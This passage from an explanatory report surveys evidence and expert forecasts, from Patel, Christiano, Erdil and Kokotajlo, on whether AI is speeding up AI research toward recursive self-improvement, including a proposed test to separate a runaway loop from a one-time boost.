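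ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly by how much.

If the pace of progress roughly doubles once, the cause could be a runaway loop or a one-time boost. Companies could get a one-time boost by moving their researchers from writing code to supervising agents, and the pace would stop rising once the move was complete. In a runaway loop, the pace should rise again as the models improve, without a matching increase in chips or staff. A cleaner test would give similar research teams different generations of AI assistant and equal computing power, then compare the models they produce.

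### Forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI development will accelerate fast. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The argument starts from progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but replies that the models solved the problem without that ability. Patel thinks the ability matters even less for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want recipes that make training more efficient, whether or not a deep theory explains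 them.

Patel also argues that much progress in AI comes from persistence and from connecting known ideas. His example is the transformer, which the researcher Sholto Douglas says people could have invented two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. TasteVal supports this part of the argument, since most of the experts' solutions and most of the stronger models' solutions combined published components. The comparison with mathematics is weaker where experiments are slow or expensive. A proof checker can check a proof in seconds or hours, but a company may need months on thousands of chips to learn whether a training method works at full scale.

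Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing of the kind. Patel agreed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, and called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. The forecast is specifically about AI research, where Patel expects the missing abilities to matter less.

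Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, similarly predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a researcher, is more doubtful. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves room for a long period in which AI greatly speeds up research without setting off an explosion. The two agreed that their probabilities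 are not hugely different, and that even the lower one is high enough for the world to need a plan.
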